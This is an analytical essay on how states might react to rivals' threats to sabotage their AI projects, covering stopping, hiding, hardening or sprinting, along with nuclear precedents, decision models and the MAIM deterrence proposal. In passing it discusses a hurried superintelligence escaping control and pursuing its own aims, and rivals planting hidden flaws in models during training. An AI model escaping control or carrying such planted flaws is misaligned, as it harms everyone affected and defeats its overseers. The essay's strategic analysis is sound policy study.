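# Racing to finish before an attack: how states respond to threats to sabotage their AI projects

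## The choice facing a state whose AI project is threatened

A state building a very powerful AI system may be threatened with attack before the system is ready. Suppose its engineers expect to finish in about eight months, and a rival government, afraid of what the system would let its owner do, has said that it may disable the project. The rival could corrupt the work through a cyberattack, cut the power to the data centres or, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. The threatened state can give way, or it can make the project harder to find or hit. It can also speed up, expecting the threat to lose its force once the system exists. Governments with nuclear weapons programmes have faced much the same choice, and researchers now ask how states with AI projects would respond to it.

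The rival's fear need not be well founded. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe it as a fear that another state will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could confer this advantage. But a government that believes it could, and that expects another state to gain it, might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent that.

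An attack of this kind is preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Karl Mueller of the research institute RAND, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), lists the possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supply, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or pay for them. "Sabotage" here means any deliberate disruption of a project from outside, from covert cyber operations to bombing.

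Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Many policymakers are likely to treat superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing would mean war between nuclear powers. Still, they think a state might risk such a war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case wrecking their work would be self-defeating. The threatened state therefore has to guess how likely an attack is, and it may judge one unlikely in any given month but still worry because a small monthly chance adds up over eight months.

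### Stopping, hiding, hardening, sprinting

The window of vulnerability lasts from the time the rival has reason to attack until the project reaches immunity, meaning that the rival can no longer stop the project or no longer dares to try. The four responses affect this window in different ways.

A state that stops its AI project removes the reason for the attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep advanced states from rushing ahead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, relies on this effect. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China feared being disempowered and began serious sabotage. This is one analyst's judgement,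 and it leaves a roughly 40 per cent chance that the United States would respond in some other way.

A state that stops needs a credible assurance that the rival will not attack anyway. It would presumably also want the rival to stop its own AI project. Delaney expects a government frightened enough to sabotage others to accept limits on its own work, which would help. It is harder to make a promise that others would still believe a few years later. Patell and Guest, who study promises by the state that leads in AI, find two difficulties. A penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy today but trivial compared with what powerful AI later makes possible, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. The same difficulties seem to apply to a rival's promise not to attack. If the rival secretly continues its AI work, the state that stopped will be less able each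 year to enforce that promise.

Hiding means developing the capability in secret. If the secrecy holds, no rival knows when or where to attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think outsiders can probably see a good deal of AI development at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They add that this could change if a dangerous capability needed only a little further training on an existing model, in which case a rival might get no warning.

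A state can harden its project by burying it, dispersing or duplicating it, or defending it, including against cyberattack. This still leaves the rival time to attack but makes an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends most of these measures to the United States as an alternative to a standoff built on threats. But they are slow and expensive, and Delaney notes that the time and money spent on them could let the rival catch up.

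A sprint is an attempt to finish the project as fast as possible, before the rival can stop it. The project remains just as vulnerable to attack, but for fewer months. Unlike a state in an ordinary technology race, which tries to finish before its competitors, a sprinting state has to finish before an attack whose date it does not know. It may feel this pressure even when it is far ahead of every competitor.

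States can combine these responses, and probably would. Delaney imagines the United States continuing under attack by using hardened underground data centres or spreading the training across many sites. A state could also agree to stop and then make a secret dash to finish. Barnett and Scher call the time this would take the "breakout time", and argue that threats of sabotage keep the peace only if rivals can detect the dash and respond before it is over. Some combinations are hard to reconcile. A faster project generally needs more chips and electricity, which are hard to hide, and spreading the work over many sites is likely to slow it down. Stopping in public while hardening for a possible restart may be the easiest combination, but to a suspicious rival it would look a lot like preparation for a dash.

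### What a sprint is for

"Finishing first" can mean two different things. One is that the state may want a capability that physically protects the project, so that a rival can no longer attack it even if it still wants to. An AI system might find and close the flaws in its own computers faster than attackers could use them, or it might design defences against missiles. Mueller counts invulnerability to enemy attack, even to a large nuclear strike, among the capabilities that enthusiasts hope for.

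The other aim is a fait accompli, a change completed before others can react, which they must then accept or suffer serious harm to reverse. The state doesn't need to be able to block an attack. An attack may have become pointless, because copies of the finished system are already stored in a dozen places, or too dangerous, because the owner could use the system to retaliate severely. Mazarr argues that a state able to reach superintelligence before anyone attacks it would in effect hold a veto over the other side's attack. Either the copies or the threat of retaliation could provide that veto.

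How a state should hurry depends on whether it wants physical protection or deterrence. A shield has to be built and has to work, and James Fearon's chapter for Perry World House stresses how long it takes to get from a brilliant design to factories, production and trained military units. If Fearon is right, a state that races for physical protection may reach its AI milestone on time and then spend months or years, still vulnerable, building what the AI has designed. A fait accompli that works by deterrence can come sooner, since the rival only has to believe in it. But a weapon can't deter a rival that hasn't heard of it, so a state that has kept its project secret has good reason to announce the weapon as soon as it is finished.

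Nuclear weapons fall almost entirely under the fait accompli. They deter an attack on a reactor by making the enemy government fear retaliation, but they don't physically stop its aircraft from getting there.

### What can go wrong when a project hurries

People often speak of "the risk" of rushing as if there were one. There are at least three, and they fall on different people.

One danger of racing is an accident, or in the case of AI a loss of control, in which the system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Rendall and colleagues hold that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that a race takes both time and researchers away from safety work. Commercial competition provides some evidence for this. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, observes in the Perry World House volume that outside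 testers in 2025 typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage grants that better safety processes explain part of the change. The companies were afraid of losing customers rather than of being attacked, so the example indicates the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size under a military threat.

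A hurried project may also produce something that does not work. This is usually a mild outcome for the rest of the world, but it could be disastrous for the state itself, because its leaders may wrongly believe they are immune to attack and act accordingly. In the case of AI, Delaney suggests that a rival could plant hidden flaws in a model during training, or claim to have done so, and that the owner might then not trust the model for military purposes. Ruling out such flaws takes careful checking, which a state in a hurry will want to skip.

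A sprint may also provoke the attack. A rival that was content to wait may see the project accelerate and decide that it must act soon or lose its chance. It may do so without good evidence. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the mere perception that an adversary is months from a breakthrough can be destabilising, because governments will act on rumours. A sprint shortens the time in which a rival can attack, but it may raise the chance of attack in each remaining month. It lowers the overall risk only if the first effect is larger.

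Sarah Kreps, also in the Perry World House volume, argues that the most dangerous time is the "ambiguous interim" before advanced AI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. Getting through this period faster could be safer, but only if other governments can watch the progress, for instance through published test results or the amount of computing power in use. A state that fears bombing has strong reason to hide this information. The argument therefore gives little support to a sprint under threat, which would tend to be secret.

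### Why nuclear programmes are the comparison

Nuclear history shows how governments acted when they knew a rival might attack an unfinished project. Nearly all the methods of preventive attack that Mueller lists have precedents in what states did, or considered doing, to nuclear programmes. Barnett and Scher cite the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The benefits of finishing are similar too. Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. A government that expects that kind of safety from completing its project has a motive to complete it quickly.

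Understanding the nuclear cases requires a few technical facts. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing it is usually the slowest part of the work. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, so engineers enrich it, nowadays mostly in centrifuges. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. By the time uranium reaches 20 per cent, the plant has done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90. The other route is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and which a chemical plant must then separate from the used fuel. A successful test explosion proves that a design works, and usually makes this known to the world. It does not prove that the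 state has a second bomb, or one small enough for a missile to carry. Some designs do not need a test. The United States dropped a simple uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design, but it did first test the more complex plutonium one.

### Where AI differs

All this is evidence about how threatened governments behave, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, for reasons that directly affect whether a sprint makes sense.

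Kreps contrasts nuclear systems, which are "hardware-bound, visible, and countable", with code that its owners can duplicate or conceal. A state must rebuild an enrichment plant that has been bombed, but if its data centre is destroyed, a copy of the trained model may survive elsewhere, although the state will still need a great many chips to run it. Being able to copy the model makes a fait accompli easier to achieve, but it also makes the model easier to steal. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead, in which case the state would gain less from sprinting and its rivals would have less reason to attack.

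The race to superintelligence also has no clear finish line, unlike a race to test a nuclear weapon, which ends on a particular day. Delaney sees no threshold at which superintelligence begins, and argues that the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters instead. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. If that is right, a sprinting state cannot tell when it has become safe, and a rival cannot easily tell when it has run out of time to act. But if AI systems take over AI research entirely, with each generation building the next (an "intelligence recursion"), a small lead might grow very quickly, and a few months could matter a great deal. Much of the disagreement about whether a sprint makes sense depends on whether one expects gradual progress or an intelligence recursion.

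The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, also differ from a state seeking its first nuclear weapon because they have had nuclear weapons for decades and could use them to retaliate. An attack on either would therefore be far more dangerous for the attacker, which ought to make it less likely and so weaken the case for hurrying.

Finally, a badly built superintelligence could escape control. Unlike a badly built bomb, which may fail to explode or kill people nearby, it might pursue aims of its own, and the harm would spread beyond the state that built it. Delaney observes that an American system outside American control would be no better for China than American domination. A rival that believed a sprinting state's promises about its intentions could therefore still want to stop the project, and would have more reason to if the state was obviously cutting corners.

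## When a threat speeds a project up, and what that costs in safety

Hurrying reduces the number of months a state is exposed to attack, but also the number it has to make its system safe. A small model, built for this reference with invented round numbers, helps show how much safety such a state would give up. Its results are not forecasts about any real project.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a rival may attack an unfinished project at any time, at a rate of λ per month. An attack ends the project, but if the state finishes first, it becomes immune at once. The chance of getting through t months without an attack is exp(−λt). At a rate of 5 per cent a month, an eight-month project has about a 67 per cent chance of finishing before an attack.

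The system may also be dangerous when it is finished. A project completed after t months ends in a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, with probability d = exp(−t/τ). The constant τ measures how slowly careful work reduces this risk. If τ is 6 months, the risk halves about every four months, so the chance of catastrophe is roughly 51 per cent for a project finished after four months and about 2 per cent for one finished after two years.

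The state values success at 1, an attack at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. A finished project is then worth (1 − d) − Cd, which equals 1 − (1 + C)d, and a plan to finish after t months is worth

V = exp(−λt) [1 − (1 + C)d].

Each extra month makes the finished system safer but gives the rival another month to attack. The best finishing date is the one at which these two effects balance. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives λ = (1 + C)(λ + 1/τ)d, and therefore

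d* = λτ / [(1 + C)(1 + λτ)].

This d* is the catastrophe risk the state accepts if it chooses its finishing date well. The table uses τ = 6 months and C = 1, which makes a catastrophe as bad as success is good.

| Attack rate per month | Best finishing time | Chance of finishing before an attack | Catastrophe risk on finishing | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 months | 81% | 3% | 0.76 |
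| 5% | 13 months | 52% | 12% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 10 months | 37% | 19% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 8 months | 21% | 27% | 0.10 |

Even a fairly weak threat has a large effect. Raising the threat from 1 to 5 per cent a month shortens the schedule by about eight months and quadruples the risk of catastrophe, while raising it from 5 to 20 per cent shortens the schedule by only about five more months. No threat makes the state finish in under about four months, because at that speed the risk of catastrophe would be 50 per cent and the finished project would be worth nothing to the state.

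Other countries would care about the chance that the project both finishes and goes wrong. That chance is about 2 per cent at the lowest attack rate in the table, 6 per cent at the next and 7 per cent at an attack rate of 10 per cent. It falls to about 6 per cent as the attack rate rises further, because attacks end so many of the dangerous projects. These figures leave out the harm that the attacks do.

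The result is sensitive to C. If the state thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good (C = 9), then at an attack rate of 5 per cent it takes about 23 months and accepts a risk of only 2 per cent, even though it has a one-in-three chance of finishing before an attack. If it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than being attacked (C = 0), it finishes in about nine months and accepts a risk of 23 per cent. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to be complacent about superintelligence. Complacency in the rival's government lowers λ and so gives the project more time, but complacency in the government building the system lowers C and makes it hurry.

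### When a threat stops the project instead

Now suppose the state can also stop the project, and that stopping is worth S. It will stop if S is greater than the value of continuing. If S = 0.3, it stops once the attack rate passes about 7.5 per cent a month, while weaker threats speed the project up.

A rival that makes a moderate threat may therefore speed up the project it wanted to stop. At an attack rate of 7 per cent a month, the state finishes in eleven or twelve months and accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, whereas a slightly stronger threat would have stopped it. Because the state acts on its own estimate of the attack rate, even a rival that fully intends to attack can make the state rush if its threats sound half-hearted.

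If S = 0, no threat stops the project, because even a very small chance of success is worth more than nothing. Some critics of sabotage proposals think that halting is as bad for a state as being attacked, which amounts to assuming that S = 0. S depends largely on whether the rival attacks anyway or carries on with its own AI project after the state halts.

Suppose stopping is worth 0.5 if the rival stops too, 0.1 if the rival carries on, and 0 if the rival attacks anyway. If a state sees a 10 per cent chance of being attacked after it stops, and otherwise an 80 per cent chance that the rival will also stop, then S, the expected value of stopping, is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.38. Any threat above roughly 5.5 per cent a month then stops its project. If the state instead expects a 50 per cent chance of attack and only a 20 per cent chance that the rival will stop, S falls to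 0.09, and the state will sprint under threats of up to about 21 per cent a month. A threat of 10 per cent a month would therefore stop the project under the first set of beliefs but lead to a sprint under the second. A rival that wants its threat to work has good reason to give a credible assurance that it won't attack a state that stops, and to accept limits on its own project.

### Pausing to harden the project

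A state might also pause work to harden the project against attack. Suppose hardening reduces the attack rate from 5 to 1 per cent a month, but during the pause the rate stays at 5 per cent and the project makes no progress. After a pause of h months the plan is worth exp(−0.05h) × 0.76, compared with 0.40 for an immediate sprint, so the pause is worthwhile if it lasts less than about 13 months. With a six-month pause the plan is worth 0.56, and the risk of catastrophe if the project finishes is 3 per cent instead of 12.

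Hardening that reduces the rate only to 3 per cent justifies a much shorter pause, of less than about six months. A stronger threat also shortens the acceptable pause. If the rate starts at 20 per cent and hardening would bring it down to 1 per cent, the pause can last about ten months. The state has more to gain from protection than one facing 5 per cent, but it is less likely to survive the pause. Burying data centres would add several years to their construction, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), so a state under serious threat could not sensibly stop work to do it. It would have to start long before the threat became serious, or build the new site while work continued at the old one.

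### What the model leaves out

The model has no rival developers. If a competitor might finish first, and the state would regard this as no better than being attacked, the competitor's monthly chance of finishing can be added to λ. A 5 per cent attack rate and a 5 per cent chance of losing the race would together produce the ten-month schedule in the table. Competition also lowers S, because stopping would end the threat of attack but not the competition.

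Attacks in the model destroy the whole project and do no other harm. A real attack might only set the work back. If the state could still expect a value of 0.2 after an attack, it would take 14 months and accept a 9 per cent risk at an attack rate of 5 per cent a month. An attack could also kill people or start a war. A state that values being attacked at −0.5 would hurry more if it continued, accepting a 17 per cent risk, but continuing would be worth only 0.18, so it would stop if S = 0.3. Even with S = 0, it would stop once the attack rate passed about 8 per cent a month. The claim that no threat can stop a project therefore holds only if being attacked is no worse than stopping.

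If the state becomes immune to attack only a year after finishing the system, and the attack rate stays at 5 per cent, the project is worth 0.20 instead of 0.40. The state would also work more slowly, taking about 15 months, because success is worth less while a catastrophe is as bad as before.

The most doubtful assumption may be that hurrying does not affect the attack rate. A 21-month project that looks less alarming is worth more to the state than the 13-month sprint at 5 per cent a month if the slower project's attack rate is below about 4 per cent. So if visible haste raises the rate even from 4 to 5 per cent, the sprint gains the state almost nothing and quadruples the catastrophe risk. Published theories of preventive war give some reason to expect haste to raise the rate.

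### The commitment problem

Attacks are destructive, so the two governments would do better to reach a settlement. The rising state could promise not to exploit its new power, and in return its rival could leave the project alone. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why such a bargain can fail even when neither side has misjudged the other.

In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand in each period, and state B accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will rise to p₂ in the next period. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will put up with, and it cannot bind itself now to ask for less. The most it can offer B in the meantime is everything at stake in the current period. Let δ be the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one, and c the cost of war to B. Then B attacks if

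δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a great deal of power and war would do it relatively little harm. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, whether or not it expects A to invade later. Any state in A's position would be tempted to use its new strength, so B can have this fear without thinking A is unusually greedy.

Fearon illustrates this with the months before the First World War. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia had grown stronger, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon concludes only that fear of a stronger Russia may have made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to AI and finds a significant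 risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

In the model, however, a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. Fearon sees something similar in older European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. A state could do the same by stopping its AI project or sharing the results. But stopping can create a commitment problem in the other direction, since a rival that keeps building becomes the rising state.

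In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that several apparently different causes of war work in this way. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding a fight. If states care greatly about the future and war destroys a fraction f of everything in dispute, a state prefers to fight now when its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than f/(1 − f). A war that destroys 20 per cent is worth starting to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to justify it.

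This is mildly reassuring about open war between nuclear powers, which could easily destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, but less so about covert sabotage. If sabotage destroyed only 2 per cent, a shift of just over two percentage points would be enough. This comparison overstates the case for sabotage, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, whereas a cyberattack may only delay a project and may lead to something worse. Still, it suggests that a government could find sabotage attractive when it would never consider bombing.

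Powell's result depends on the speed of the shift in power as well as its size. When power shifts gradually, the rising state can keep making concessions that leave its rival better off than fighting would. A sprint speeds up the shift and leaves less time for these concessions, so it gives the rival a stronger reason to attack.

### Hidden programmes and early attacks

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, power shifts whatever the rising state decides. An AI project is a deliberate investment, and a threat might persuade a state not to make it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies investments of this kind. When a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to finish in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The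 rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

The same threat can thus stop a visible project and encourage a hidden one. It also puts a state at risk if it has stopped but can't prove it, because even a rival that means to keep its promise not to attack may do so if it suspects cheating. That promise is worth more when inspectors can check that the project has stopped.

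*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when the attack would come. One state can invest in a nuclear programme, and another watches it through imperfect intelligence. Unless they make a deal, the watching state attacks once a bomb seems imminent. In the model, the first state can get a bomb before the other expects it, and the watching state can start a war by mistake.

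The programme has two stages in the fuller version of the model. In each period it may advance, and the watcher may learn which stage it has reached. Bas and Coe prove that, without a deal, the state keeps investing whenever it can, even though the watcher will attack as soon as it learns the programme is in the second stage. If no intelligence arrives, the watcher becomes more suspicious and may eventually attack on suspicion alone. If the second stage is faster than the first, suspicion levels off, because a programme that had reached it would probably have produced a bomb already. If it is slower, the watcher eventually becomes almost certain that the programme has reached it. This reasoning assumes that everyone learns of the bomb as soon as it is built, and a finished AI system might not be so obvious.

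Once the programme is in the second stage, the state is trying to finish before it is detected. If each month the state has a chance p of finishing and the watcher has a chance q of finding out, the state finishes first with probability p/(p + q − pq), provided the watcher attacks only on firm intelligence. If q is 20 per cent, raising p from 10 to 20 per cent increases the state's chance of finishing first from about 36 to 56 per cent. The state in Bas and Coe's model decides only whether to invest, not how fast to work, but these numbers show why it would want to speed up near the end. The worked model assumes a constant attack rate, so it does not capture this. A state that expected the attack to come late could afford to be careful early on and then rush the final months. This would be an awkward order for an AI project, because those final months are the only time engineers can test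 a nearly finished system.

According to Bas and Coe, the progress of nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of what has happened between states seeking the bomb and states that might attack them. They also find that delaying programmes or improving intelligence can encourage proliferation. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their work in Chicago Policy Review, includes sabotage among the measures that may have such unintended effects. One plausible reason is that a state considering an attack can wait longer if it has more time or better information, which makes it safer for another state to start a programme.

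In work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe argue that such deals are most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A state that expects to be offered a late deal will refuse an early one and carry on. In the worked model, S rises as the project nears completion. A state might therefore hurry to get a better deal for stopping, with no firm intention of finishing. Outsiders would find this hard to tell from a sprint to immunity.

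### Races without an attack

The rising state doesn't choose how careful to be in any of these theories of preventive war. Developers do make that choice in models of technology races, but nobody in those models can attack, so developers cut safety only because someone else might finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, where 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever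 is lower.

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. If two teams at maximum enmity know their own skill, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. Unlike a state under threat of attack, a team with no competitors would have no reason to cut safety.

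The finding about knowledge can be consistent with Debs and Monteiro's model, in which transparency prevents war, because the two concern different facts. The finding is about teams learning how capable their competitors are, while Debs and Monteiro model a rival learning whether a state is investing in a dangerous capability. An inspection agreement might confirm that a project has stopped without revealing how good its engineers are, but inspecting a project that is still running would probably reveal their skill as well.

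In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds it first gains A and the other gains B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than half, of being first.

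Acceleration is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 1.6. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, instead of the 6 each they would have got by keeping to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 2, each country will hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. The countries then need a way to reassure each other, which is why RAND's authors recommend verification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

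Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. Until AGI arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If careful development brings better returns, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, because those returns are likely to continue for many rounds. The higher the chance of arrival, the more the prize for being first affects each country's choice. The model keeps this chance fixed, but in a real race it would probably rise, making restraint harder as it became more important.

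Neither country in the RAND model can choose to attack the other's project, although c can include the danger of conflict between great powers. A threat of sabotage could be added by assuming that a country expects to lose an extra amount k whenever it accelerates. If it thought the other country would hold back, it would hold back too as long as c + k were greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), so a large enough threat could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual restraint is stable. If it thought the other would accelerate, it would bear c whatever it did, and only a k greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) would restrain it. In the example with c = 1, k would have to be more than 0.6 in the first case and more than 1.6 in the second. But such a threat works only if the rival spares a country that keeps to the careful pace. If the rival would attack any project that came close to finishing,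 slowing down would not protect a country from attack, and it would again have reason to hurry.

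## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects, and the objection that they invite a sprint

MAIM is the best-known plan for slowing AI down with threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state facing such threats to hold back. Several critics give reasons to think such a state might hurry instead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer many of the critics, though not always on this point.

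### What MAIM threatens

Under MAIM, a state provokes sabotage by starting a project that could put it too far ahead for rivals to resist. The clearest example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Rivals would fear both that the owner would dominate them and that it would lose control of the AI. A project is at risk of sabotage as soon as any one rival finds the danger unacceptable.

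The possible attacks form a ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, breaking into staff phones, spying on facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
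| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

According to the proposal, physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck gets no warning to stop and may run the training again.

The three authors expect restraint because they think no state can reliably protect a large AI project. Missiles can destroy data centres above ground, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage those a state had spent years burying. A state that expects to lose its project before completion has little reason to start. To keep projects vulnerable, the authors want governments to make the escalation ladder public, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects.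 Their precedent for the last measure is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They hope the standoff will allow time for a safer arrangement, and do not intend it to last for decades.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker would suffer a devastating reply. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so a state can avoid it by not attacking. Under MAIM, sabotage comes before a project is finished, so if finishing brings immunity, a state can escape the threat either by stopping or by finishing sooner.

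*Superintelligence Strategy* itself gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were falling behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper makes this comparison to show why races are dangerous, but officials who would take such a risk to avoid falling behind might also take it to avoid an attack.

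### If stopping costs as much as being attacked

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that even a believable threat would stop a determined state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state would lose essentially as much by halting as it would in a MAIM attack, because it would lose the programme either way. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an attack would not harm a dedicated state enough to deter it.

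A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let success be worth 1, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, and let stopping be worth S. Suppose an attack leaves the state worse off than stopping by an amount x, and let q be its chance of finishing first. Carrying on is then worth q + (1 − q)(S − x), and the state stops only if

q < x / (1 − S + x).

If the RAND researchers are right, x is zero and the state continues however low its chance of finishing first, q. If S is 0.3, the state stops when q is below about 13 per cent if x is 0.1, or below about 42 per cent if x is 0.5. A state just below the threshold may be able to raise q above it by sprinting.

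Whether x is zero depends on the kind of attack. A state that gives up a recursion keeps its chips, staff and ordinary AI services, all of which it might lose in a bombing, so it clearly loses less by stopping than by being bombed. Covert sabotage may set it back only a few months, in which case it does better to suffer the attack and try again than to stop for good. The claim that the two losses are equal is therefore too simple, but deterrence is still difficult because the attacks a rival would be most willing to carry out are the least likely to make stopping worthwhile.

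Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races on. They argue that its rivals can escalate gradually to show how alarmed they are. The racing state will have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it refuses to negotiate and fortifies its project, others will know that its intentions are hostile. These are reasons for a rival to want a sabotage policy, but they do not show that the threatened state would slow down, and a state that puts everything into speed need not fortify its project. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response. That does contradict the RAND researchers, but it depends on the higher steps of the ladder, where an attack would harm the state far more than stopping would and might start a war.

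Their suggestion that threats can steer a state towards less risky methods is a better answer. If rivals attack recursions but mostly leave slower research alone, the state can reduce the danger of attack by changing its method. For example, a recursion that took six months under an attack rate of 20 per cent a month would have about a 30 per cent chance of finishing before an attack. A slower, two-year project would have the same chance at an attack rate of 5 per cent a month, and a better one at any lower rate. It would probably also be safer when it finished. A selective threat could therefore make the slower method more attractive, even to a state that insists on building superintelligence.

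This works only if the rival can tell the two methods apart and spares the slower one. Both kinds of research might take place in the same data centre, on the same chips. A rival that fears superintelligence built by any method also has little reason to spare the slower project as it nears completion.

### Outrunning the threat

Mazarr's veto argument applies directly to MAIM. The more a state fears sabotage, the more it would gain from reaching superintelligence early enough to block or deter an attack.

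The argument holds only if superintelligence arrives fairly suddenly and is useful for defence or retaliation almost at once. Mazarr expects neither, which would mean that no single step in AI progress would bring a veto. The argument is stronger as a reply to the case for MAIM on its own terms. If a recursion could quickly give one state overwhelming power, as that case claims, then a threatened state has a reason to complete one.

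Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, because each country has hundreds of AI-related targets. This seems to conflict with the veto argument, since a state that does not believe a threat has no need to rush to finish before an attack. Both points can hold if the threat is too weak to make a state stop but strong enough to worry it, and the worked model predicts that a state will hurry in that case. Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are easier to disrupt. They point to poor security at most laboratories and to a supply chain for advanced chips so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

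Much depends on how long the final stage lasts. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

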